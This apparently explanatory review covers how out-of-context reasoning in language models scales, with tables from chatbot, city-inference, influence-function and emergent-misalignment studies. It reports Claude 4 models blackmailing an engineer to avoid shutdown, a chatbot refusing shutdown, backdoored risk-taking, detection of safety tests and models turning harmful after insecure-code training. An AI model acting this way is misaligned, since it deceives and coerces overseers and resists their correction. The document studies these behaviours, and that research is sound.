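# How out-of-context reasoning changes with the scale of language models

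## What is out-of-context reasoning, and what does it mean for it to scale?

Out-of-context reasoning happens when a language model reaches a conclusion by reasoning over knowledge from its training, without the facts or the reasoning steps appearing in its prompt or output. A language model is a program that continues text; the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. AI safety researchers are interested in this ability partly because people cannot read reasoning that a model doesn't write out. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring it at several model sizes to help predict when models will be able to recognise a safety test from what they read about such tests in training. Such a forecast needs a trend, which requires some agreement on what is growing and how to measure it.

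### Parameters, training and the forward pass

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Models in the published experiments have between about a hundred million and several hundred billion parameters. Pretraining sets the values of these parameters. The network predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text, while an algorithm keeps adjusting the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The network accumulates facts this way because storing them improves its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller collection of text. Developers use it to turn the pretrained model, called the base model, into an assistant, and researchers use it to teach a model facts they have made up.

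A network produces each token in a forward pass, which is a single run through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves through the layers in one direction only. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) explain how this can be a problem for a question such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The network has to retrieve John Lennon first and his wife second. If the fact about the performer is in the 20th layer and the fact about the marriage is in the 10th, Lennon's name becomes available only after the pass has gone through the layer where it was needed.

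Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, avoids this problem. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name becomes part of the input, and the next forward pass can use it from the first layer.

### One question, answered two ways

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer, gives the standard illustration. Someone asks a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells it to answer immediately. The model replies "Camilo José Cela", which takes out-of-context reasoning. If the model first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize that year, and then gives the same answer, it is reasoning in context, because the year is in the text for it to use. The year is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts, and the question is called a two-hop question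 because answering it takes two facts.

Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure whether the model has simply memorised the answer to the whole question, and says they look for combinations that nobody is likely to have written down. Taylor Swift and Cela seem to be such a combination.

Definitions vary somewhat. Under the early one from Berglund and colleagues, a model reasons out of context if a training document affects its output and seeing the link between document and prompt takes real understanding. They add that nearly all reasoning by language models fits this definition to some degree. The narrower definition, which requires the steps to be absent from the prompt and output, is easier to apply because an experimenter can check the text. It also allows filler tokens, contentless text such as counting to 300 before answering, which gives the network more computation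 but contains no step of the argument.

### Three forms of the ability

In one form of out-of-context reasoning, a model acts on a description from its training text. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements about invented chatbots, including that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Latent's assistant would reply to a question about the weather. A model passed if it replied in German, even though the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German and the training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies.

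A model can also infer a pattern that no single document states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned models on thousands of distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Together, the distances identify it as Paris. The models were then asked what City 50337 was, or what people commonly eat there. In the paper's formal version, the training documents and test questions both depend on a hidden value *z*, but the test questions are of a different kind from anything in training. Much of this reasoning probably happens during training. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt and no chain of thought than it did after fine-tuning, so it is unlikely that the fine-tuned model recalls scattered examples and works out the answer when asked.

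The remaining form is chaining stored facts, as in the Taylor Swift question. The source of the facts matters a good deal. Natural facts are real ones that the model learned in pretraining. Synthetic facts are ones that an experimenter invents and teaches it, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. With synthetic facts, the experimenter knows that no earlier text connected the two. But models that chain natural facts may fail completely on pairs of synthetic ones learned from separate documents, which is known as the two-hop curse. A simpler failure, the reversal curse, involves a single fact. After training on "A is B", a model is no more likely than chance to produce A when given B.

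### What "scale" refers to

People who say that an ability improves with scale may mean the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D*, or the training compute *C*, the total count of arithmetic operations. A common approximation, which *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) uses, ties the three together:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² operations. Training a model half that size on twice as much text takes the same number of operations, but there is no particular reason to expect the two models to be equally good at chaining facts.

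Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute (*The Geometry of Thought*, 2026). Because loss is averaged over all kinds of text, it could keep falling for a long time while an ability that helps with only a few tokens in a million did not improve. So we have to measure how out-of-context reasoning changes with scale, because we can't infer it from the scaling laws.

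### Three kinds of trend evidence

The most direct way to test the effect of parameter count is to compare models of different sizes within one family, as Berglund and colleagues did with four sizes of GPT-3 and two of LLaMA-1. Models in a family share a design and much of a training recipe, which rules out many other explanations for differences in their performance. But larger models usually also have more layers, and their developer may have trained them on more text. The smaller models also did worse at the chatbot tasks even when the description was in the prompt, so part of any improvement with size reflects skill at the task itself, and only the rest reflects reasoning from memory.

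Tests of successive commercial models show what the strongest systems can do. In January 2026, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* that, without a chain of thought, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of a set of two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%, the last two with filler tokens. The rise is large but hard for outsiders to explain, because size, data, architecture and later training all change between model generations, and the companies disclose little about any of them.

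Closed models are also awkward to test. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer for it and marked as wrong any response that contained reasoning. He allows a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

Researchers who want to identify causes train small models from scratch on data they control completely. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Only some of these people appeared in training text that combined two facts. For the others, accuracy on two-hop questions was 1% at both 124 million and 774 million parameters, although the models got over 90% of the single facts right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained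 an eight-layer network on abstract symbols instead of language. They could tell for every test question whether each of its two facts had appeared in a two-hop training example, which is impossible with a commercial model because its pretraining text is secret.

Such experiments cannot show how far their results generalize. Karmim and colleagues argue that more parameters would not help, because extra capacity cannot supply a missing training signal. They may be right, but their largest model is only about six times the size of their smallest, and far smaller than the models people use. They also leave open whether ordinary long documents, in which related facts often appear together, have the same effect as their specially written examples.

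### Measuring it

Accuracy is the simplest measure, but it means little without a baseline. If a test has thirty possible names, a random guess is right 3.3% of the time. The right baseline is often less obvious. For the chatbot tasks, Berglund and colleagues used the 2% that GPT-3 scored before any fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues thought a model without fine-tuning was too easy to beat, since it often refuses to answer. In one of their tasks, the model learns 19 hidden functions. They calculate the baseline by asking about one function and scoring the reply against the definition of another, which accounts for a model's tendency to answer "x + 14" whatever the question. Greenblatt wrote his questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

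Accuracy measures only whether the model's answer is right. Log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, is a finer measure because it can change long before that answer becomes the most probable one. In an invented example, a family of models is fine-tuned on some facts and then asked for a name that follows from them. At every size, the most probable wrong answer has a probability of 0.3, and a random wrong name has 0.0001. At any given size, the probabilities are the same for every question, and the model always gives its most probable answer.

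| Parameters | Probability of the right name | Natural logarithm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0% |
| 10 billion | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0% |
| 100 billion | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0% |

The right name has become a thousand times more probable, but accuracy has stayed at 0%, so measuring accuracy alone would suggest that the ability is absent and the trend is flat. If this trend in probability continued, the right name would overtake the wrong answer at 3 trillion parameters, and accuracy would jump from 0 to 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, but a threshold turns it into pass or fail, so the result looks like a sudden jump. This does not explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers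 have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures.

The example includes a random wrong name because fine-tuning may teach a model only that the answer is one of thirty unusual names, which makes all thirty more probable, including the right one. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) therefore averaged the log-probability of each correct name over ten prompts the model had not seen and compared it with the figure for a randomly chosen wrong name. Only a difference between the two counts as evidence that the model has learned the link. Balesni and colleagues similarly compared the loss on correct answers with the loss on shuffled ones. They could do this for Llama and Qwen, whose parameters are public, but not for GPT-4o. The newest systems are often commercial, and results for commercial models tend to rest on accuracy alone, which is a coarser measure.

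For chained facts there is a further difficulty. A model may miss a two-hop question because it cannot combine the facts or because it never knew one of them. The compositionality gap separates the two. Let *K* be the number of two-hop questions for which the model answers both single-fact questions correctly, and *W* the number of those on which it still gets the two-hop answer wrong. Then

$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{W}{K}$$

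Suppose a test has 200 two-hop questions. A small model can state both facts for 120 of them and answers 48 of those 120 correctly, so *W* is 72 and the gap is 72/120, or 60%. A larger model can state both facts for 180 and answers 72 of those correctly, so its gap is 108/180, also 60%. If both models get all the other questions wrong, accuracy on the whole test rises from 24% to 36%, even though the larger model is no better at combining the facts it can state.

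The denominator is worth checking whenever a paper reports a gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes the gap in its text as a proportion of examples. That could mean all 200 examples, which would make the small model's gap 36%, but the caption to the results shows that the denominator is the number of questions whose single facts the model gets right.

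The measure can be too low or too high. Shortcuts lower it. For example, text about "Imagine" often mentions Yoko Ono, so a model might go from the song to Ono without passing through Lennon. Unreliable knowledge of the facts raises it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, argue that one correct answer does not prove a model reliably knows a fact, and they include a question only if the model answers consistently across several phrasings of each fact. This removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that the usual test would have included, and the measured failure rates fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

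Even the stricter version can skew comparisons between model sizes. A larger model knows more obscure facts, so its *K* includes questions that the smaller model's *K* leaves out, and the facts in those questions may be harder to chain. Scoring the two models only on questions where each knows both facts would fix this but leave a smaller sample.

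## Do larger models act better on descriptions they have only read in training?

Among the models of 2023, larger ones did act better on such descriptions. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned six models on descriptions of invented chatbots, and the largest acted on the descriptions nearly four times as often as the smallest. But most of that gain came from three of the seven tasks, and some of it probably arose because larger models are better at the tasks themselves. More recent experiments use better training text and newer models, but they mainly compare model sizes on whether a model believes what it has read.

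### The chatbot experiments

Berglund and colleagues used their chatbot tasks as a harmless stand-in for safety tests. They were concerned about situational awareness, which is a model's ability to know that it is a model and whether it is being tested. Besides Pangolin, which answers in German, they tested six other chatbots. Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's telephone code. Kakapo picks out the name in a text, Narwhal judges whether a text is positive or negative, and Quokka always says it is helpful, harmless and honest. As with Pangolin, the training text included no examples of their replies.

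The researchers first fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description. They then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, in prompts that named the chatbot but left out its task. Accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to noise in grading one task. Training for five passes through the documents did not improve accuracy over training for one.

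To mimic pretraining, where the same fact appears in many wordings, Berglund and colleagues next had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%. Variety mattered more than quantity here, because with the number of documents fixed, the model beat the baseline even when only a tenth were paraphrases and the rest were copies. They do not establish why paraphrases help. One plausible explanation is that a model can predict 300 copies of a sentence by memorising it, while predicting 300 different wordings favours storing what they have in common.

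They also added three auxiliary chatbots, with 50 examples of each one doing its task, to teach the model that chatbots behave as described. These examples had no effect on their own, but combined with paraphrases they raised the largest GPT-3's score to 37%.

In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker or by a feature, such as a "64k context window", so the model had to combine two documents. The question about Latent's assistant is one example. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had the best average, at 9%.

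### Accuracy by size

The table shows accuracy on the easier, single-document version after training with both paraphrases and auxiliary examples. The four GPT-3 models range from ada, the smallest, to davinci, with 175 billion parameters.

| Task | ada | babbage | curie | davinci | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 76% | 98% |
| Antonym | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% | 51% | 31% |
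| Telephone code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentiment | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Name | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Wrong answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Average | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% | 22% | 23% |

(The GPT-3 scores for single tasks are rounded to the nearest 10%, so their averages do not match the columns exactly.)

The GPT-3 average rises with each increase in model size, but almost all of the difference between ada and davinci comes from the fixed sentence, the antonyms and the telephone codes. No GPT-3 model ever answered in German or gave a deliberately wrong answer in these runs. The LLaMA averages are nearly equal, and the smaller model did better on antonyms. The two LLaMA models differ in size by less than a factor of two, so comparing them reveals little about a trend. The evidence for improvement with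 size therefore comes from GPT-3.

The advantage of larger models is fairly robust to the wording of the prompt. The four GPT-3 models ranked in the same order with all five of the main prompt formats, although their scores varied a lot. When the prompt looked like a line of Python code, for example, scores ranged from 0% for ada to 19% for davinci. Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern on a separate set of tasks that they chose by an automatic procedure. But when they put a worked example from an auxiliary chatbot before the question, intending it as a hint, no model scored above 8% and the ordering by size disappeared.

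A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. In the two-document version, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German when given one particular prompt, though they never did so in the easier runs shown in the table. Chance can't explain a German reply to an English question, so the models had some ability that the other prompt didn't bring out.

### Remembering a description and acting on it

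A small model might fail to act as Pangolin because it never learned what Pangolin does. To check, Berglund and colleagues tested whether the models could recall the descriptions, using 50 prompts kept out of training. Given enough paraphrases, even the smallest models recalled the descriptions about as well as possible. Larger models needed fewer examples, but the difference that remained was in how well the models carried out the task.

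Some of that difference has nothing to do with memory. Curie may know perfectly well that Aardvark gives telephone codes and still not know the code for Zimbabwe. To measure skill at the tasks separately, Berglund and colleagues ran them with the description in the prompt, after some examples of following unrelated instructions. Their idea of splitting accuracy into two components can be written as

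$$A_{\text{out}} = A_{\text{in}} \times r$$

where $A_{\text{in}}$ is accuracy with the description in the prompt, $A_{\text{out}}$ is accuracy when the model has only read it in training, and $r$ is the ratio between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 20% with the description in front of it and 8% from memory, while a large one scores 80% and 32%. Accuracy from memory has quadrupled, but $r$ is 40% for both models, so the whole gain comes from skill at the task. If the large model had scored 56% from memory, $r$ would have risen to 70%, and reasoning from training would have improved as well.

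In the actual results, accuracy from memory was always the lower of the two, and the gap between them widened between the 6.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. The wider gap doesn't settle the question, because the gap also widens, from 12 points to 24, in the invented case where $r$ rises. The measured ratio followed no consistent pattern. The comparison is also rough, because only the models answering from memory had been fine-tuned. So the experiments show that larger GPT-3 models act on descriptions more often, but not how much of the improvement comes from better out-of-context reasoning.

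*Tell, don't show*, from later in 2023, gives another reason to expect a modest effect of scale. In its experiments, statements in the training text conflicted with the pattern in the training examples. The statements influenced what models predicted, and more so in larger models, but the increase with size was much smaller than on many ordinary benchmarks.

Even if a model's tendency to act on a description barely shows in accuracy scores, it can matter when later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The prompts asked how Pangolin would review a film. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and an answer in German earned a further 10, a bonus the prompts did not mention. Models previously trained on text about Pangolin were answering in German 88% of the time after 500 steps,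 and ended with an average reward of 9.16. Models whose earlier training text left out Pangolin never learned to earn the bonus and levelled off at 0.94.

### Tracing an answer back to its training documents

The chatbot experiments train a model on a few thousand added documents and look for an effect. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead started with an output and estimated which pretraining documents had made it more likely. They did this for four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

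The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again with an extra copy of it and see how the output changes. Doing this for millions of documents would be absurdly expensive. An influence function estimates the result with calculus:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ is its loss on document $z$, and $f$ is the log-probability of the output under study. The gradient $\nabla L$, with its minus sign, gives the direction in which training on the document would move the parameters. $H$ describes how steeply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement most in directions where it would sharply raise that loss. The first term converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the log-probability of the output.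 An influence of 0.1 means that one more copy of the document would make the output about 11% more probable. Values above that were rare, which suggests that typical outputs depend on a great many documents. $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it.

In one test, the output was a chatbot's refusal to let people shut it down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages only shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about the Anglican church after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in the desert. In another test, the output solved an arithmetic problem about selling clips. One of the small model's most influential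 passages was about a legal dispute over clips in a lift. The large model's second most influential passage was a calculation of an average number of friends.

Grosse and colleagues also translated two of their test prompts and outputs into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English passages influenced the translated outputs. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size. But for simple facts, such as which index people use to measure inflation, the passages that most influenced even the smallest model often contained the answer.

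This fits the idea that larger models make more use of a document's meaning. Two further cases are at least close to acting on a description. In both, a chatbot described acquiring resources as a rogue AI would, and the training passages that most influenced the large model were nearly all articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

Word order was an exception. Grosse and colleagues invented a statement, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and tested how much various training sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came last. If the name came first, the influence dropped to what the name alone would have produced, so the model had learned nothing useful about who held the office. Similarly, passages with English followed by Mandarin helped a model translate into Mandarin, but swapping the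 two languages usually cut the influence at least tenfold, and this held across model sizes. Larger models drew on more abstract similarities between texts but still depended on word order.

The proposed explanation is that a network processes earlier words from its lowest layers upward, but forms its detailed prediction of the next words in the top layers. Training on a sentence that starts with "Zorald Pfaff" therefore changes different parameters from those the network needs to produce the name at the end of a sentence.

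All of these results need some caution, because the method estimates small changes around the finished model and could miss connections that form during training. The four models were also smaller than the one that had written the chatbot's answers, so the researchers were partly asking why a small model would produce something it might never have written. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. One fundamental reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. The contrast between the smallest and largest models is large enough to take seriously, but it concerns estimated influence, while the chatbot experiments test behaviour directly.

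### Changing what a model believes

Researchers now use the idea behind the paraphrases on a much larger scale. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a claim as true, and researchers train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) typically used 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For example, they taught Llama 3.3 70B that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Then they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually applied the false claims in such tasks, unless the claims were blatantly absurd.

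These tests are demanding checks of whether a model applies what it has read, but they don't isolate out-of-context reasoning, because a model can write "450°F" early in its answer and then reason from that text.

The difference between remembering a claim and applying it appears here too. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how diverse they were, starting from paraphrases of a single account. Diversity made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but a large difference when they asked about its consequences. Paraphrases had raised GPT-3's score from almost nothing to 17% in 2023, but paraphrases alone are a poor way to teach a model to answer these harder questions about consequences. A model can also apply a claim that it rejects in another context. One trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics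 problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues compared model sizes by implanting six false claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. On open questions, the models' belief in the claims was roughly level across sizes, with scores already near the maximum. Belief rose with size when a model had to choose between the true and false versions in a multiple-choice question, or read a full account of each and judge which was more likely. It also rose with size in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which the researchers trained on invented conversations because OpenAI did not offer training on plain documents.

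They suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning. This is plausible, but they developed their method on Llama 3 70B, which then scored highest, and the method may have been tuned in its favour. More importantly, the trends they describe across the open-source families come from questions about the claim itself. They describe no trend for the oven code or the maintenance budget, which would be closer to the chatbot tasks.

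In the chatbot experiments, putting a claim in the prompt gave higher accuracy than training on it, but it seems to produce weaker beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way of training models to accept whatever facts their prompts contain. This method worked better than prompting the original model, but under sustained argument, models abandoned the resulting beliefs more easily than beliefs learned from 10,000 training documents.

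### Changing how a model behaves

The same technique can change how a model acts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used documents about a fictional situation to get Qwen3.5-27B to include a particular marker in its outputs. The documents were built from 11 key facts, with 75 types of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, or 33,000 ideas in all. Each idea became between one and ten documents, which gives at least 33,000 documents, compared with 300 paraphrases per chatbot in 2023.

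Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tried it on a more serious problem. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, argue that the models were falling back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI, much of it from science fiction (as was the scene with Hal that topped the list for the refusal to shut down). As evidence, they point out that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

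They wrote new training documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptation in dilemmas very similar to the tests lowered the average rate of bad conduct on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

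It is hard to say how much of the large drop from 65% to 19% comes from acting on a description. The constitution documents describe how Claude should behave, but the stories show AIs behaving that way, and a model could simply imitate them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. This happened on a smaller scale with ada, which could recall what Aardvark does but could not do it.

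Their result also comes from changing the training text, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would change more. The experiment with Qwen3.5-27B used only one model size. The GPT-3 experiment is still the clearest comparison of conduct across sizes in these studies. Repeating it with current models and more varied documents, and also scoring each model with the description in the prompt, would show whether the ratio $r$ rises with size.

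## Do larger models infer better what their training data only implies?

GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5 at inferring facts that its training documents imply but never state. This is the best-known evidence that the ability grows with scale. Comparisons within a single model family are rare, and their results conflict.

Researchers call working out such facts inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is harder than the chatbot tasks, where some document always stated what Pangolin does.

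### Naming a city from its distances

In its City 50337 experiment, *Connecting the Dots* replaced the names of five large cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with code names and used 5,045 training documents about each city. One document might give the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres, and another might place City 50337 north of Kinshasa. Each distance included a random error of up to 200 kilometres, so that a model could not simply match it to a memorised figure.

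A single distance leaves a whole circle of possible places. If the hidden city has latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$, its distance $d_i$ from a known city at $(\varphi_i, \lambda_i)$ on a globe of radius $R$ satisfies

$$\cos(d_i/R) = \sin\varphi\,\sin\varphi_i + \cos\varphi\,\cos\varphi_i\,\cos(\lambda-\lambda_i)$$

Two distances usually narrow the answer to two points, and a third shows which is correct. A model could predict its training documents by memorising hundreds of distances, but that would not help it predict the distance to a known city that was absent from training. For such cities, GPT-3.5 was off by only 283 kilometres on average, so it had probably stored something like a location.

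When asked which city the code name stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. It also gave a 57% probability to the right local food in a five-way choice where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The prompt helped a little by explaining that a GPS company had given real cities code numbers, so the model had to infer only which city it was, not that the code name stood for a city.

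The five cities were also favourable cases. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers attribute these errors to pretraining, which they think left the model with a preference for famous places.

### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

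The other four tasks have the same structure.

| Task | One training document | What the model must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | The result of one flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The formula |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Both formulas |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each variable |

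GPT-3.5 gave the hidden parity values an average probability of 80%, where guessing would give 50%. It could write out many of the simple functions, including x + 883, but never x + 5, for which it often suggested x + 2 or x + 3. It also struggled with formulas that both multiply and add. On the mixture task, it did poorly but beat the baseline. The researchers did not train GPT-4 on the functions task because of the cost.

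GPT-4's average was higher on all the other tasks. For coins, mixtures and parity, it was no better than GPT-3.5 at predicting unseen examples of the training task, so its advantage on those tasks didn't come from learning the training data better. For cities, it predicted distances better, with an error of about 180 kilometres, which may explain part of its lead. The researchers chose the training settings using GPT-3.5 alone, which, if anything, should have favoured GPT-3.5.

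In the coin task, GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones and GPT-3.5 could not, but neither was good at saying whether a coin landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time. Telling those apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, and the training data had 1,500 flips per coin, so it contained enough evidence. Every model preferred the answer 80%, but those trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. This difference alone was enough to identify which coins 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models were trained on.

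OpenAI may also fine-tune the two models differently, and the researchers call for more careful experiments before anyone draws conclusions about scale. Their one comparison within a family, using Llama 3 on the parity task, gave mixed results. The 8-billion-parameter model was better at stating the hidden values, while the 70-billion-parameter model was better at using them in some pieces of code.

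### Describing a learned habit

A model can also infer its own tendencies from its training data. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices that followed a consistent policy, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. No document labelled the options as risky or safe. The models trained on risky choices still described themselves as risk-seeking when asked, with no examples in the prompt. Models trained to write insecure code also described their code as insecure.

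*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) points out two possible explanations for why a model trained to take risks calls itself a risk-taker. The model may have some access to its own tendencies, or the training may also make it more likely to describe itself that way.

A more precise test used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The models were fine-tuned to choose on behalf of 100 invented shoppers, such as a Macbeth who is looking for a flat. Each shopper had random weights for five features, such as ceiling height, and the training data showed 50 choices per shopper but never the weights. After fine-tuning, the correlation between each model's stated weights and the weights implied by its choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, a difference well within the margin of error. The weights stated before fine-tuning had almost no relation to those implied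 by the choices. Size seems to have made little difference here, although OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model.

The simplest version of the task doesn't need a very large model either. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and every answer described the trained preference correctly. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model described its insecure code correctly in 85% of answers. In a game where the model tries to get someone to say a secret word, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters identified the word in 56% to 66% of answers. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show that accuracy declines with size, but they make a high minimum size unlikely, at least for simple habits.

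### A single added direction

There may be less to all this than the word "reasoning" suggests. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city, function and risk tasks with Gemma 3, using 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with original matrix $W$ and input $x$, the output becomes

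$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{k}BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the small trained matrices, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition, and $k$ is the number of independent directions it can use. If $k$ is 1, then $Ax$ is a single number, so the addition always lies along the same line and only its amount varies. Wang and colleagues allowed 64 directions. Even so, the vectors that the trained layer added at different words lay almost entirely along one line.

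They then replaced LoRA with a single trained steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. In the city task, they added it only where the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning. They hypothesize that the model already has a representation of Tokyo linked to what it knows about the city, so training only needs to find a vector that makes the code name act like "Tokyo". The model would then use that existing knowledge to answer questions about food correctly.

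If this is correct, training still has to combine evidence from many documents to find the vector. But a larger model might do better only because it has clearer concepts, not because it reasons better. Unclear concepts might also explain why GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul instead of Ankara. Wang and colleagues tested only one model size, so this remains a guess.

Models also cannot always report a behavior they have learned. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger was present, and had some success in getting them to report this backdoor. Gemma 3 learned the same kind of behavior almost perfectly but could not report it. A larger model, or one trained differently, might have been able to.

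The fine-tuning method can determine whether the ability appears. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Gemma's layers, the model almost completely failed to name cities or describe functions, but fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer on the same data worked. They think that training every layer led the model to overfit. Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI's service makes such choices for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's lead is good evidence that the newer model did better as OpenAI offered it, but much weaker evidence that its size was the reason.

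### Broad changes from narrow training

The largest comparisons of model size concern a different effect, called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including arguments for wiping out humanity. Emergent misalignment may be a form of inductive reasoning, if the model infers from the code what sort of assistant would write it.

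In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in score between the two versions, averaged over two training runs for the open models. A positive number means insecure code made the model worse.

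| Model | Parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base model | 671 billion | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion (estimate) | 2.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.53 |
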